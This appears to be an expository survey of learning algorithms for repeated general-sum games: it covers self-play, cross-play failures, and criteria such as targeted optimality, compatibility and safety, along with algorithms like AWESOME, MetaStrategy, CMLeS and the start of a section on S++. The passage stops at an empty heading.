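# Learning to play well against varied opponents and copies of oneself in general-sum games

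## General-sum games and what self-play can and cannot teach

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a zero-sum game such as chess, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other side's loss. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict, as they do in most trade and negotiation.

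In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. When several agents learn in one environment, each is a player in a game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that game theorists usually assume the players know the rules and payoffs, whereas learning agents often have to discover both by playing. How well a trained agent does depends on whether the other player has fixed habits, is still learning, or is a copy of the agent. Researchers call any other player an opponent, whether or not it is hostile.

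### Four small games

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy picks one action for each situation, and a mixed strategy gives each action a probability. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the others' given strategies. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. A player's security value is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. It equals the worst-case average payoff of the strategy whose worst case is best.

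Four two-player games come up again and again in this research. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, use these payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

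A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defecting is the best response to any strategy. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. The security value is also 1.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The table again comes from DiGiovanni and Zell:

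| Stag Hunt | Stag | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| **Rabbit** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or if both hunt rabbit. Hunting rabbit guarantees a payoff of 1, which is the security value. Hunting stag has a higher expected payoff if the other player hunts stag with probability above one fifth.

Chicken describes two drivers heading towards each other. Each one swerves or stays on course, and if both stay, they crash. *Reinforcement Learning* has these payoffs:

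| Chicken | Swerve | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Stay** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, one favouring each driver, and a mixed equilibrium in which each driver stays with probability one third and earns about 4.67 on average. If both swerve, each earns 6, but either could earn 7 by staying instead. Swerving guarantees a driver at least 2, which is the security value.

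Chicken's payoffs vary between papers, so a score means little unless the payoffs are reported with it. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives 3 each for a double swerve, 4 and 2 when one driver stays, and 1 each for a crash. The ranking of outcomes is the same, but the crash is milder relative to the rest, and in the mixed equilibrium each driver now stays half the time.

The last game is Bach or Stravinsky, also known as battle of the sexes. Two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

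| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either concert is an equilibrium. The security value is 2/3, and only a mixed strategy achieves it. If the row player picks Bach one time in three, their average payoff is 2/3 whichever concert the other player chooses.

### Repetition and commitment

Players who meet repeatedly can base their actions on what happened in earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. A player who always defects against it earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Alternating between defection and cooperation averages 2 per round, and steady cooperation earns 3. The best response to tit-for-tat in a long game is therefore to cooperate. DiGiovanni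 and Zell point out that an agent which mistook a tit-for-tat player for one with fixed habits would defect forever. Tit-for-tat also loses very little to a constant defector, earning 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, meaning that it depends only on the previous round. In a game with two actions, five probabilities fully describe any memory-one strategy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 in the first round and after any round in which the opponent cooperated, and with probability 0 after any round in which the opponent defected.

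Commitment changes a game in a different way. Suppose that one player, the leader, fixes a strategy irrevocably, and that the follower sees it and plays a best response. The strategy that earns the leader the most under these conditions is the Stackelberg strategy. For one driver in Chicken it is easy to find:

- If the leader commits to swerving, the follower compares 6 for swerving with 7 for staying, and stays. The leader gets 2.
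- If the leader commits to staying, the follower compares 2 for swerving with 0 for crashing, and swerves. The leader gets 7.

No cell in the table gives a payoff above 7, so no mixture of the two actions can beat committing to stay. In other games a mixture is better. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which the leader gets 1 at the ordinary equilibrium, 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to a nearly even mixture of two. It also explains why the best commitment is never worse for the leader than an equilibrium, at least if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. These results assume a single leader; if both drivers in Chicken play the Stackelberg strategy of staying, they crash.

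### Why self-play works in two-player zero-sum games

Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version as a loop. The learner samples an action for every player from its own current strategy. It then works out which of its own actions would have earned more, shifts its strategy toward them, and repeats. The method needs no records of human play, and it produces as much data as the computer can simulate. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess and Go this way.

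Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, where a theorem stands behind the method. Suppose that training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 uses strategy $x^*$, player 2 uses $y^*$, and player 1 earns $v$ on average. Since $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, player 2 cannot earn more by switching to anything else. In a zero-sum game, player 2 earns more exactly when player 1 earns less. It follows that no strategy of player 2 can push player 1 below $v$. The same reasoning with the roles swapped shows that $y^*$ holds player 1 down to $v$, so no other strategy could have guaranteed more. In symbols, with $u_1$ for player 1's average payoff:

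$$\min_{y} u_1(x^*, y) = \max_{x} \min_{y} u_1(x, y) = v$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy secures it against any opponent, including those unlike its training partners. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, notes that equilibria of these games are also interchangeable. If two training runs find different equilibria, player 1's strategy from one run and player 2's strategy from the other still form an equilibrium, so separately trained agents don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

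Even here, the theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible result against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each action a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, it breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every round. The theorem also applies only once training has reached an equilibrium or come close to one. Simple learners can cycle through strategies in rock-paper-scissors without ever settling, which is why some methods train against the average of all past strategies.

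### Where the guarantee fails

The proof infers that player 1 earns less when player 2 earns more, which isn't always true in a general-sum game. Player 2 can change strategy in a way that lowers its own payoff and lowers player 1's even more. Playing an equilibrium strategy does not protect player 1 if player 2 makes such a change by accident.

Suppose two developers each train a pair of agents by self-play in Bach or Stravinsky. The first pair learns to meet at Bach and the second at Stravinsky. Both runs look completely successful, because in each run one agent earns 2, the other earns 1, and neither could do better by changing alone. But if the row player from the first run is paired with the column player from the second, one goes to Bach, the other goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0 in every round. Either could have guaranteed an average of 2/3 per round with the right random mix of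 the two choices, whatever the other did.

This would happen often. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, expect learners that start from random strategies to reach either equilibrium of this game equally often. Two independent runs would then disagree half the time. The average payoff per agent would drop from 1.5 in self-play to 0.75 in cross-play, where agents from different training runs meet. Playing the game's mixed equilibrium does not protect the row player either. It means picking Bach two times in three, which earns 1/3 on average against someone who always picks Stravinsky, half the security value.

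MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call this kind of loss vulnerability and measure it as the gap between what a strategy earns with its training partners and the least it can earn against a stated set of new ones. The row player who learned to go to Bach has a vulnerability of 2, its entire payoff. They also mention a full-scale case, DORA, a self-play agent that played the board game Diplomacy well against its own copies but poorly against human-like players.

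The guarantee fails with three players, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. In a voting game that Ge and colleagues analyse, three players each choose 0 or 1. Everyone gets nothing if all three agree; otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the other player loses 1. Self-play can settle on all three players choosing 0. An agent trained this way loses 1 in every round against two opponents who always choose 1. More self-play would not help, because the right choice depends on opponents that the agent has never observed.

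### Three sources of difficulty

General-sum games are hard for learning agents because they often have several equilibria, the opponents may be learning too, and the players' interests conflict.

When a game has several equilibria, training may end at a poor one. Wang and colleagues study a harsher Stag Hunt in which two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 6. Hunting has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts more than seven times in eight. Early in training the partner acts roughly at random, so learners often move towards foraging and stay there. Milder payoffs or different learners can change the result. In the Stag Hunt of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings of agents ended with both hunting stag, but some ended at the worse equilibrium or the mixed one.

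A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff as if the other players' strategies were fixed, but those players are learning too. Two such learners may never settle, even in a game with two actions each. A player can also exploit the other's learning. In the version of Bach or Stravinsky in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, some agents played a best response and had no reason to switch actions when they earned nothing, so the learning agents had to adapt to them. When the row player faces a learner who currently prefers Stravinsky, its immediate best response is to give in and earn 1 per round. If it holds out for Bach instead, it earns 0 for a few rounds and may then earn 2 per round. If the other player also holds out, it earns 0 forever.

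If the players' interests did not conflict, an agent could solve much of this by going wherever its partner went last time. In Bach or Stravinsky, that may mean accepting the smaller share, and a partner who notices can insist on that outcome. The symmetric game has an obvious compromise, since the players can take turns and earn 1.5 each. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, removed that compromise by changing the payoffs to 4, 1 for Bach and 2, 2 for Stravinsky. Bach now gives the larger total and Stravinsky the larger minimum, so two reasonable ideas of fairness favor different concerts. The researchers trained agents with LOLA, a method that takes the opponent's learning into account. Agents from separate runs cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the modified concert game different runs had settled on different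 concerts, and cross-play between them failed. With another learning method, agents that could switch between ideas of fairness did much better, but a partner who accepted only one idea always got its way.

### What "effective" and "safe" ask of an agent

An effective agent earns close to the most it can against its current opponent. This means playing the best response to a player with fixed habits, cooperating with tit-for-tat, and reaching an outcome that is good for both when it plays a copy of itself. A safe agent never earns much less than it could have guaranteed itself whatever its opponent did. (Some researchers instead use "safe" to mean that copies of an agent avoid disaster when they meet.) Powers and Shoham formalized these demands as three criteria in 2004, but the informal versions are enough to see why the demands are hard to meet together.

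Safety alone is easy to achieve. An agent that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma is perfectly safe, but it earns only 1 per round against a copy of itself, while two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each. In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that both play their security strategies earn 2/3 each, less than half of what they would earn by taking turns. To do better, an agent has to use some rounds to find out what sort of opponent it faces. Tit-for-tat tests its opponent with a single cooperative move. In Chicken, the equivalent test is to stay on course and see whether the other driver swerves, but if both drivers try it at once, they crash.

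## Algorithms that classify their opponent and keep a guaranteed minimum

Several algorithms published between 2003 and 2013 use the early rounds to identify what kind of opponent they face, choose a strategy to suit it, and fall back on a dependable strategy if that choice does badly. Nearly all of them are given the game's payoffs in advance and observe every past action, so they only have to learn the opponent's strategy.

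### AWESOME and the objections to it

A stationary opponent draws its action from the same probabilities in every round. Early researchers sought an algorithm that learns a best response to stationary opponents and settles on a Nash equilibrium in self-play. The AWESOME algorithm (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007), first presented in 2003, provably does both with any number of players and actions. An earlier method, WoLF-IGA, had a proof only for two players with two actions each, and it needed to observe the opponent's exact probabilities, whereas AWESOME needs to observe only the actions played.

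AWESOME stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". It computes one equilibrium before the game and starts by playing its part of it. It divides the game into epochs of many rounds each, and after each epoch it checks whether every player's action frequencies match the equilibrium. If they don't, it plays a randomly chosen action, and later switches if another action would have done clearly better against the last epoch's play. If the frequencies shift too far from one epoch to the next, the players are evidently not stationary, so AWESOME discards everything it has learned and restarts from the equilibrium.

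Even when a player randomizes as expected, its action frequencies in an epoch will sometimes cross a threshold by chance. With fixed thresholds and epochs of fixed length, AWESOME would therefore keep restarting. To prevent this, it lengthens the epochs and tightens the thresholds at rates that leave a positive chance that no further false alarm ever occurs. AWESOME also tests its own action frequencies, because an opposing copy would restart if they crossed a threshold, and the two copies have to restart together.

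Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), objected that these demands concern how an agent plays, when what matters is how much it earns. Two tit-for-tat players in the Prisoner's Dilemma fail a rule that calls for settling on a stationary equilibrium, although they earn three times as much as two constant defectors, who satisfy it. Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken makes the same point:

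| Chicken | Swerve | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Stay** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Drivers who take turns staying on course average 2.5 each, more than the 2 they get if both always swerve. Powers and Shoham also objected that the demands cover only stationary opponents and copies, and that they apply only in the limit, so an algorithm could satisfy them and still play badly for any finite number of rounds.

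### Regret, and why tit-for-tat defeats it

Game theorists had an older standard that does concern payoffs. An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. If the agent plays $a_t$ and the opponent plays $b_t$ in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

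A no-regret algorithm drives its average regret per round to zero or below against any opponent, and several simple algorithms do this. Having no regret implies safety, because the best single action always does at least as well as the security value.

Suppose an agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for 100 rounds and earns 300. Because the opponent cooperated every time, constant defection scores 400 under the formula, and the agent has a regret of 100. But an agent that actually defected in every round would have earned only 103, with 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. The formula treats the opponent's moves as fixed, although a tit-for-tat player's moves depend on the agent's. Powers and Shoham trace the problem to the standard's origin in games with large populations, where one player's behaviour hardly affects anyone else's. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma,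 a no-regret agent has to end up defecting.

### Three criteria

Powers and Shoham's replacement has three parts. Each applies for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, and each sets a floor for the agent's average payoff $\bar{u}$:

- **Targeted optimality:** $\bar{u} \ge V_{BR} - \varepsilon$ against every opponent in a chosen target class, where $V_{BR}$ is the average payoff of a best response to the actual opponent.
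- **Compatibility:** $\bar{u} \ge V_{self} - \varepsilon$ in self-play. To find $V_{self}$, discard every Nash equilibrium that another equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other, and take the player's lowest payoff among the rest.
- **Safety:** $\bar{u} \ge V_{sec} - \varepsilon$ against any opponent at all, where $V_{sec} = \max_{x}\min_{y} u(x,y)$ is the security value.

The agent must reach these minimum payoffs with probability at least $1-\delta$ in every game longer than $T_0$ rounds. $T_0$ may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of outcomes in the game and the spread of the payoffs. This rules out algorithms that learn only in the limit or need exponentially many rounds to do so.

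The target class is a parameter, and the algorithm learns more slowly when the designer chooses a wider one. Compatibility is a weak requirement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium gives each player 1, so two copies that always defect satisfy it. In Chicken, no equilibrium is better than another for both drivers, and the lowest equilibrium payoff is 1. This equals the security value, so compatibility requires nothing beyond safety in that game.

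### How MetaStrategy works

MetaStrategy, the algorithm that Powers and Shoham designed to meet the criteria, targets stationary opponents. It combines three simple strategies. BullyMixed commits to the Stackelberg strategy and waits for the opponent to give in. The second component plays a best response to the opponent's past action frequencies, and when several actions are about equally good, it picks the one that is kindest to the opponent. Maximin is the strategy that secures the security value. The algorithm runs as follows:

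1. It plays BullyMixed for a fixed number of rounds.
2. For a second fixed period it keeps bullying as long as this pays what it should. In any round where recent earnings fall short, it switches with some probability to a best response.
3. It compares the opponent's action frequencies at the start with those at the end. If they are close, it treats the opponent as stationary and adopts a best response to the whole history.
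4. If the opponent has changed and bullying is paying off, it goes on bullying.
5. In all other cases it adopts a default, which is a best response to the opponent's most recent rounds.
6. For the rest of the game it plays the chosen strategy, but switches to maximin for a while whenever its average drops below the security value.

The random switch in step 2 is for self-play. In Chicken, two copies both start by staying on course and crash every round. Eventually one randomly switches and swerves, which is the best response to a driver who always stays. The other copy then gets its target payoff and keeps staying on course. Self-play therefore usually ends in an equilibrium where one copy gets 4 and the other gets 1.

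Powers and Shoham state that MetaStrategy meets all three criteria with a learning period $T_0$ proportional to $(b/\varepsilon)^3/\delta$, where $b$ is the spread of the payoffs and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance makes the learning period eight times as long.

They then ran a tournament on GAMUT, a program that generates random examples of many well-known kinds of game. Each pair of algorithms played 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted, which favours slow learners. The field had six other learning algorithms and four fixed strategies. MetaStrategy earned more than any rival against every opponent except itself, against which BullyMixed earned more. In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, and the two bullying strategies finished near the bottom.

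### Opponents that remember

MetaStrategy's target class does not include tit-for-tat. If a rule assumes its opponent is stationary, it defects against tit-for-tat and earns 1 per round instead of 3. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), widened the class to opponents whose action probabilities depend on the last $k$ rounds, which includes tit-for-tat with $k=1$.

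No learner can do as well as possible against every opponent in this class. Suppose an agent faces either a player who always cooperates or a grim-trigger player, who cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The best response to the unconditional cooperator is to defect every time, which earns 4 per round, and the best response to grim trigger is to cooperate every time, which earns 3. Both opponents behave identically until the agent defects. If it never defects, it earns 3 per round against the unconditional cooperator, 1 less than it could have. If it defects once to find out which opponent it faces, it can earn at most 1 per round from then on against grim trigger, 2 less than it could have.

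Powers and Shoham offer two ways around this. The first is to restrict the class of opponents, for instance to those that react only to the agent's past actions and not to their own. This rules out grim trigger, which can keep punishing with only one round of memory because it sees that it defected last time. The second is to compare the agent with the best average payoff it could still reach after an arbitrary opening sequence of moves, so that it isn't penalized for opportunities it lost while exploring.

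The Manipulator algorithm keeps MetaStrategy's plan but replaces two parts. To find a best response, it counts what the opponent did after each history of $k$ rounds and works out which cycle of its own actions would earn the most. It replaces the bullying strategy with a version of Godfather, which picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values and plays its own half of it. If the opponent doesn't play the other half, Godfather holds the opponent to its security value until it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat when the chosen outcome is mutual cooperation.

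Manipulator's version can also mix its actions and offer an uneven split. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time and demands that the opponent always cooperate. An opponent that complies earns 1.5 per round, still above its security value of 1, and the agent earns 3.5. An opponent that defects once earns 2.5 on average in that round and 0 in the next, when it cooperates while the agent punishes it. It would have earned 3 by complying in both rounds, so the threat deters defection despite the uneven split.

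Exploration can take a long time because the training period depends on $|A|^k/\lambda$. Here $|A|$ is the number of joint outcomes in one round, $|A|^k$ is the number of possible histories of length $k$, and $\lambda$ is the smallest probability the opponent gives to any action. For opponents that react only to the agent's actions, $\lambda$ is set to 1. In a game with two players and two actions each, there are 4 histories of length one, 1,024 of length five, and more than a million of length ten.

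Manipulator had the highest self-play payoff in the 2005 tournament, which used the same format, and came first in nearly every kind of game. Plain Godfather did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its signal was clearer, with no exploratory moves mixed in, and because it waited longer for opponents to cooperate. Being slow to change strategy hurt Godfather in games where a player has to adapt. Manipulator did less well in the most adversarial games, such as rock-paper-scissors, because it had no deal to offer.

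Powers and Shoham ran these contests to test their own entries. A later comparison, *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014), was less favorable to sophisticated methods. It found that Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner, had the lowest regret against almost every opponent, and that AWESOME did better only against itself. But this measure of regret penalizes cooperation with tit-for-tat, so the result is weak evidence about which algorithm would earn the most against opponents that respond to its actions.

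### Teaching and recognizing copies

Godfather works by teaching, and Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, use a small game to explain why an agent might want to do this:

| Teaching game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player 1 more than Up whatever the column player does. But a column player that learns will respond to Down with Left, which leaves the row player with 2. If the row player keeps playing Up, the column player learns to play Right, and the row player gets 3. LOLA and related methods later tried to influence opponents in this way by following gradients. S++, which was tested against both people and programs, combined this kind of influence with other strategies.

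The 2007 paper also replaces compatibility with a stronger requirement, that two copies reach an outcome where neither could do better without the other doing worse. This rules out mutual defection. To meet the requirement, the new algorithms use a handshake in which each copy plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then a different action for the same number. A stationary opponent is very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance. Copies that recognize each other then coordinate on a plan that maximizes their total payoff while giving each at least its security value.

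The handshake worked well in tests. In two-player GAMUT games, copies of the algorithm for stationary opponents averaged 0.496 each, against 0.400 for copies of Q-learning and 0.103 for copies of the maximin strategy. With four players, the scores were 0.559, 0.340 and 0.023. However, these gains depend on every copy following the same protocol, which an independently designed agent would not follow even if it were also built to cooperate.

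### When the memory length is unknown

PCM(A), the 2007 algorithm for opponents with memory, must allow for the longest memory in its target class, so it explores every history of that length even if the actual opponent remembers much less. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) introduced CMLeS, which avoids this unnecessary exploration. CMLeS needs only an upper limit $K_{max}$ on the memory length and learns the true length $K$ as it plays.

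If an opponent remembers $K$ rounds, its next move depends only on the last $K$ joint actions. The agent can treat these as the state of its environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a best response. To find $K$, CMLeS keeps a separate model of the opponent for every memory length from 0 to $K_{max}$ and compares each model's predictions with those of the next longer one. Beyond the true length, extra history adds no information, so any remaining differences are sampling noise. CMLeS therefore picks the shortest model from which point on all differences are small enough to be noise. It explores by treating rarely visited histories as highly rewarding, which leads it to visit them until it has enough data.

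Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents*, give a bound on the number of rounds needed. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it grows as

$$\frac{N_K \, K_{max}^3 \, T^3}{\varepsilon^7},$$

where $N_K$ is the number of histories of length $K$ and $T$ is how many rounds ahead the agent plans. $N_K$ still grows exponentially with the opponent's memory, but $K_{max}$ enters only as a cube. The tolerance is expensive, since halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 128.

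The tests used a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other two players defected if the agent had defected in any of the last five rounds. With $K_{max}=10$, there are more than a billion histories of the maximum length but only 32,768 of the true length, five. CMLeS identified the true length after about 2,000 rounds and was earning close to the maximum payoff by 16,000 rounds in the 2010 test and 20,000 in the 2013 test. When the other players followed this rule only half the time and otherwise played at random, it needed about 30,000 rounds. AWESOME and PCM(A) did much worse in both cases. Chakraborty and Stone got these speeds in the 2013 tests by requiring a flat 20 visits per history, because the visit counts required by the theory were far too high to be practical.

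CMLeS has a weaker self-play guarantee than PCM(A). The published version converges to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, so two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting. Its target class also leaves out grim trigger and any other opponent that can put the best response permanently out of reach.

After the 2010 paper appeared, Chakraborty and Stone found that the algorithm could violate its safety guarantee by settling on a poor model of an opponent outside the target class and earning less than the security value indefinitely. In the corrected version, the agent checks its average at intervals and plays maximin for long enough to bring the average back up. The extra rounds dilute the earlier loss but do not recover it. An agent that has fallen short by 0.5 per round for 1,000 rounds needs another 9,000 rounds at its security value to reduce the average shortfall to 0.05.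 Any safety guarantee stated as a long-run average has this limitation, so it offers little protection in a short game or one where a single bad outcome is ruinous.

### Choosing how much to risk

An agent can also limit its exposure in every round. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, start from an agent that has some prediction $p$ of the opponent's next move and doesn't know how far to trust it. Their method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, has two settings. The weight $w$ is the probability that the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the method assumes that the opponent knows the agent's strategy and plays a best response to it. The safety margin $r$ is how far below the security value the agent is willing to let its expected payoff fall. The agent picks the mixed strategy $x$ that maximizes

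$$w\,u_1(x, p) + (1-w)\,u_1(x, BR(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_1(x, y) \ge V_{sec} - r \ \text{ for every action } y,$$

where $BR(x)$ is the opponent's best response.

The main example is a five-move relative of rock-paper-scissors with a security value of 0, in which some pairs of moves give both players a bonus. Suppose the agent predicts Rock and sets $r$ to 1.5. If $w$ is below 0.6, it mixes two moves and earns 0.7 whether the opponent plays Rock or a best response. If $w$ is above 0.6, it always plays the move that beats Rock by the most. It then earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and loses 0.5 if the opponent plays a best response. If $r$ is 0, the agent ignores the prediction and plays all five moves equally often.

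In round $n$, the margin grows by $1/n$ plus whatever the agent's strategy earned above the security value in the previous round. Earning less than the security value reduces it. The agent can therefore risk its past gains, but it soon returns to maximin if an opponent exploits it.

Damer and Gini tested the method over 100 rounds against opponents that knew the agent's mixed strategy. When the opponent used this knowledge to maximize its own payoff, the method took 10 to 20 rounds to detect this and then did well by playing as a Stackelberg leader. When the opponent used it to hurt the agent, the method fell back to the security value. The method did worse against a learner that changed its behaviour after 50 rounds. By then the agent had built up a large margin and a firm belief that the opponent was not playing best responses, so it reacted slowly. An opponent could in principle exploit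 this by losing on purpose for a while.

### Safe agents reward bullies

In the version of Chicken above, a driver who always swerves gets at least 1, the security value. Against a driver who always stays, the swerving driver gets exactly 1 while the other gets 4. Powers and Shoham report that MetaStrategy likewise always yields to BullyMixed and gives up the better outcome in games like Chicken. The criteria require it to swerve against a driver who always stays, because that driver is a stationary opponent and swerving is the best response.

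Powers and colleagues discuss the problem in their 2007 paper. If a driver in Chicken knows that the other's algorithm is safe, its best plan is to stay on course forever. Two safe algorithms can therefore never be best responses to each other in this game, and anyone who expects to meet a safe agent has a reason to use a bully. Powers and colleagues respond to the general worry about exploitation by arguing that opponents who know the algorithm may well use this knowledge to coordinate, and that the security value limits the damage if they don't. This is reasonable for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an exploiter can take little from an agent that can always defect. In Chicken, however, a bully leaves the other agent with exactly its security value, so guaranteeing that value doesn't protect the agent from being bullied.

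*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) adds a criterion based on the opponent's incentives. An algorithm is non-exploitable if an opponent cannot benefit from a strategy that prevents the algorithm from earning more than some fair value. The paper's algorithm, LAFF, has a set of sub-algorithms, each optimal for one class of opponents, and searches for the one that suits the current opponent. When it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair solution.

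In Chicken, an agent can't deter a bully this way and also keep its guaranteed minimum while the bullying lasts. Suppose that the bully always stays and the agent stays in a fraction $q$ of the rounds. The bully averages $4(1-q)$ and the agent averages $1-q$. If the fair outcome is taking turns, which gives each player 2.5, bullying stops being profitable only once $q$ reaches 3/8, and the agent then earns 0.625. A safe agent has to average within $\varepsilon$ of its guaranteed minimum of 1, which keeps $q$ below $\varepsilon$ and leaves the bully with almost 4.

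Whether deterrence is worthwhile depends on the opponent. If the opponent's developer is still deciding which algorithm to deploy and knows how the agent will respond, the agent may never have to carry out its threat. If the bully is a fixed program that nobody will revise, punishing it only lowers both players' payoffs.

*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) proposes the egalitarian bargaining solution as the fair value to aim for in self-play. This solution gives each player at least its maximin value. Two learners that are initially uncertain about their own payoffs can reach it with total regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the average regret per round tends to zero. But an opponent may have a different definition of fairness, as in the modified concert game of Stastny and colleagues. An agent that punishes every departure from its own definition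 will then punish opponents that were not trying to exploit it.

### Regret against opponents that respond

Another line of work changes the definition of regret. Ordinary regret is a misleading measure for tit-for-tat because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. The natural remedy is to count what the agent would have earned if it had behaved differently and the opponent had responded to the change. No algorithm can meet this standard without further restrictions. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) showed that no algorithm can minimize regret against fully adaptive opponents in the games it studies, and *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proved that no learner can reliably cooperate with every adaptive partner.

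*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) works out which restrictions are needed. Its measure, Repeated Policy Regret, compares the agent's total payoff with the most it could have earned using a different series of strategies, taking into account all of the opponents' later reactions. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, and each earns 0.6 per round in the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players that minimize ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each.

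The average regret vanishes only if the alternative strategies do not change too quickly and neither they nor the opponents have perfect memory. Limiting memory to the last few rounds is not enough, because a player can use its own moves to carry information forward. Grim trigger does this with a single round of memory, since it defects whenever it defected in the previous round. Liu and colleagues therefore require that the influence of past events fade exponentially.

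Three methods minimize the new regret. The first needs a solver for hard optimization problems, and such a solver may be impractical to build. The second considers only deviations in a single round, which makes the problem much easier. The third works on the full regret but needs opponents that change their strategies slowly. If all players use suitable versions of these methods, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game. In experiments on games such as Stag Hunt, the methods reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs.

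However, the conditions exclude some familiar opponents. All three methods require that any action an opponent might take after one history also be possible after every other. Exact tit-for-tat breaks this rule because it never cooperates after a defection. A tit-for-tat player that sometimes moves at random can qualify for two of the methods. The single-round method has a much stricter condition. In a two-player game, an opponent that cooperates half the time after one history must cooperate at least 44% of the time after any other.

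## S++, a learning algorithm tested against other algorithms and against people

Most of the guarantees in the previous section take hold only after thousands of rounds, which is far too slow for playing with a person. The computer scientist Jacob Crandall designed S++ to find a good strategy within tens of rounds. It is an expert algorithm, which chooses among ready-made strategies called experts. MetaStrategy also combined ready-made strategies, but it followed a fixed schedule, whereas S++ reconsiders its choice throughout the game.

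In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) judges such algorithms by their disappointment, which is how much more the agent would have earned by following its best expert from the first round, with the opponent responding to that expert throughout. An algorithm that guaranteed zero disappointment would meet Powers and Shoham's three criteria if its experts included one suited to each.

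No algorithm can guarantee this, because an opponent such as a grim-trigger player can forever punish a move that the agent could not have known was a mistake. The evidence for S++ therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### How S++ works

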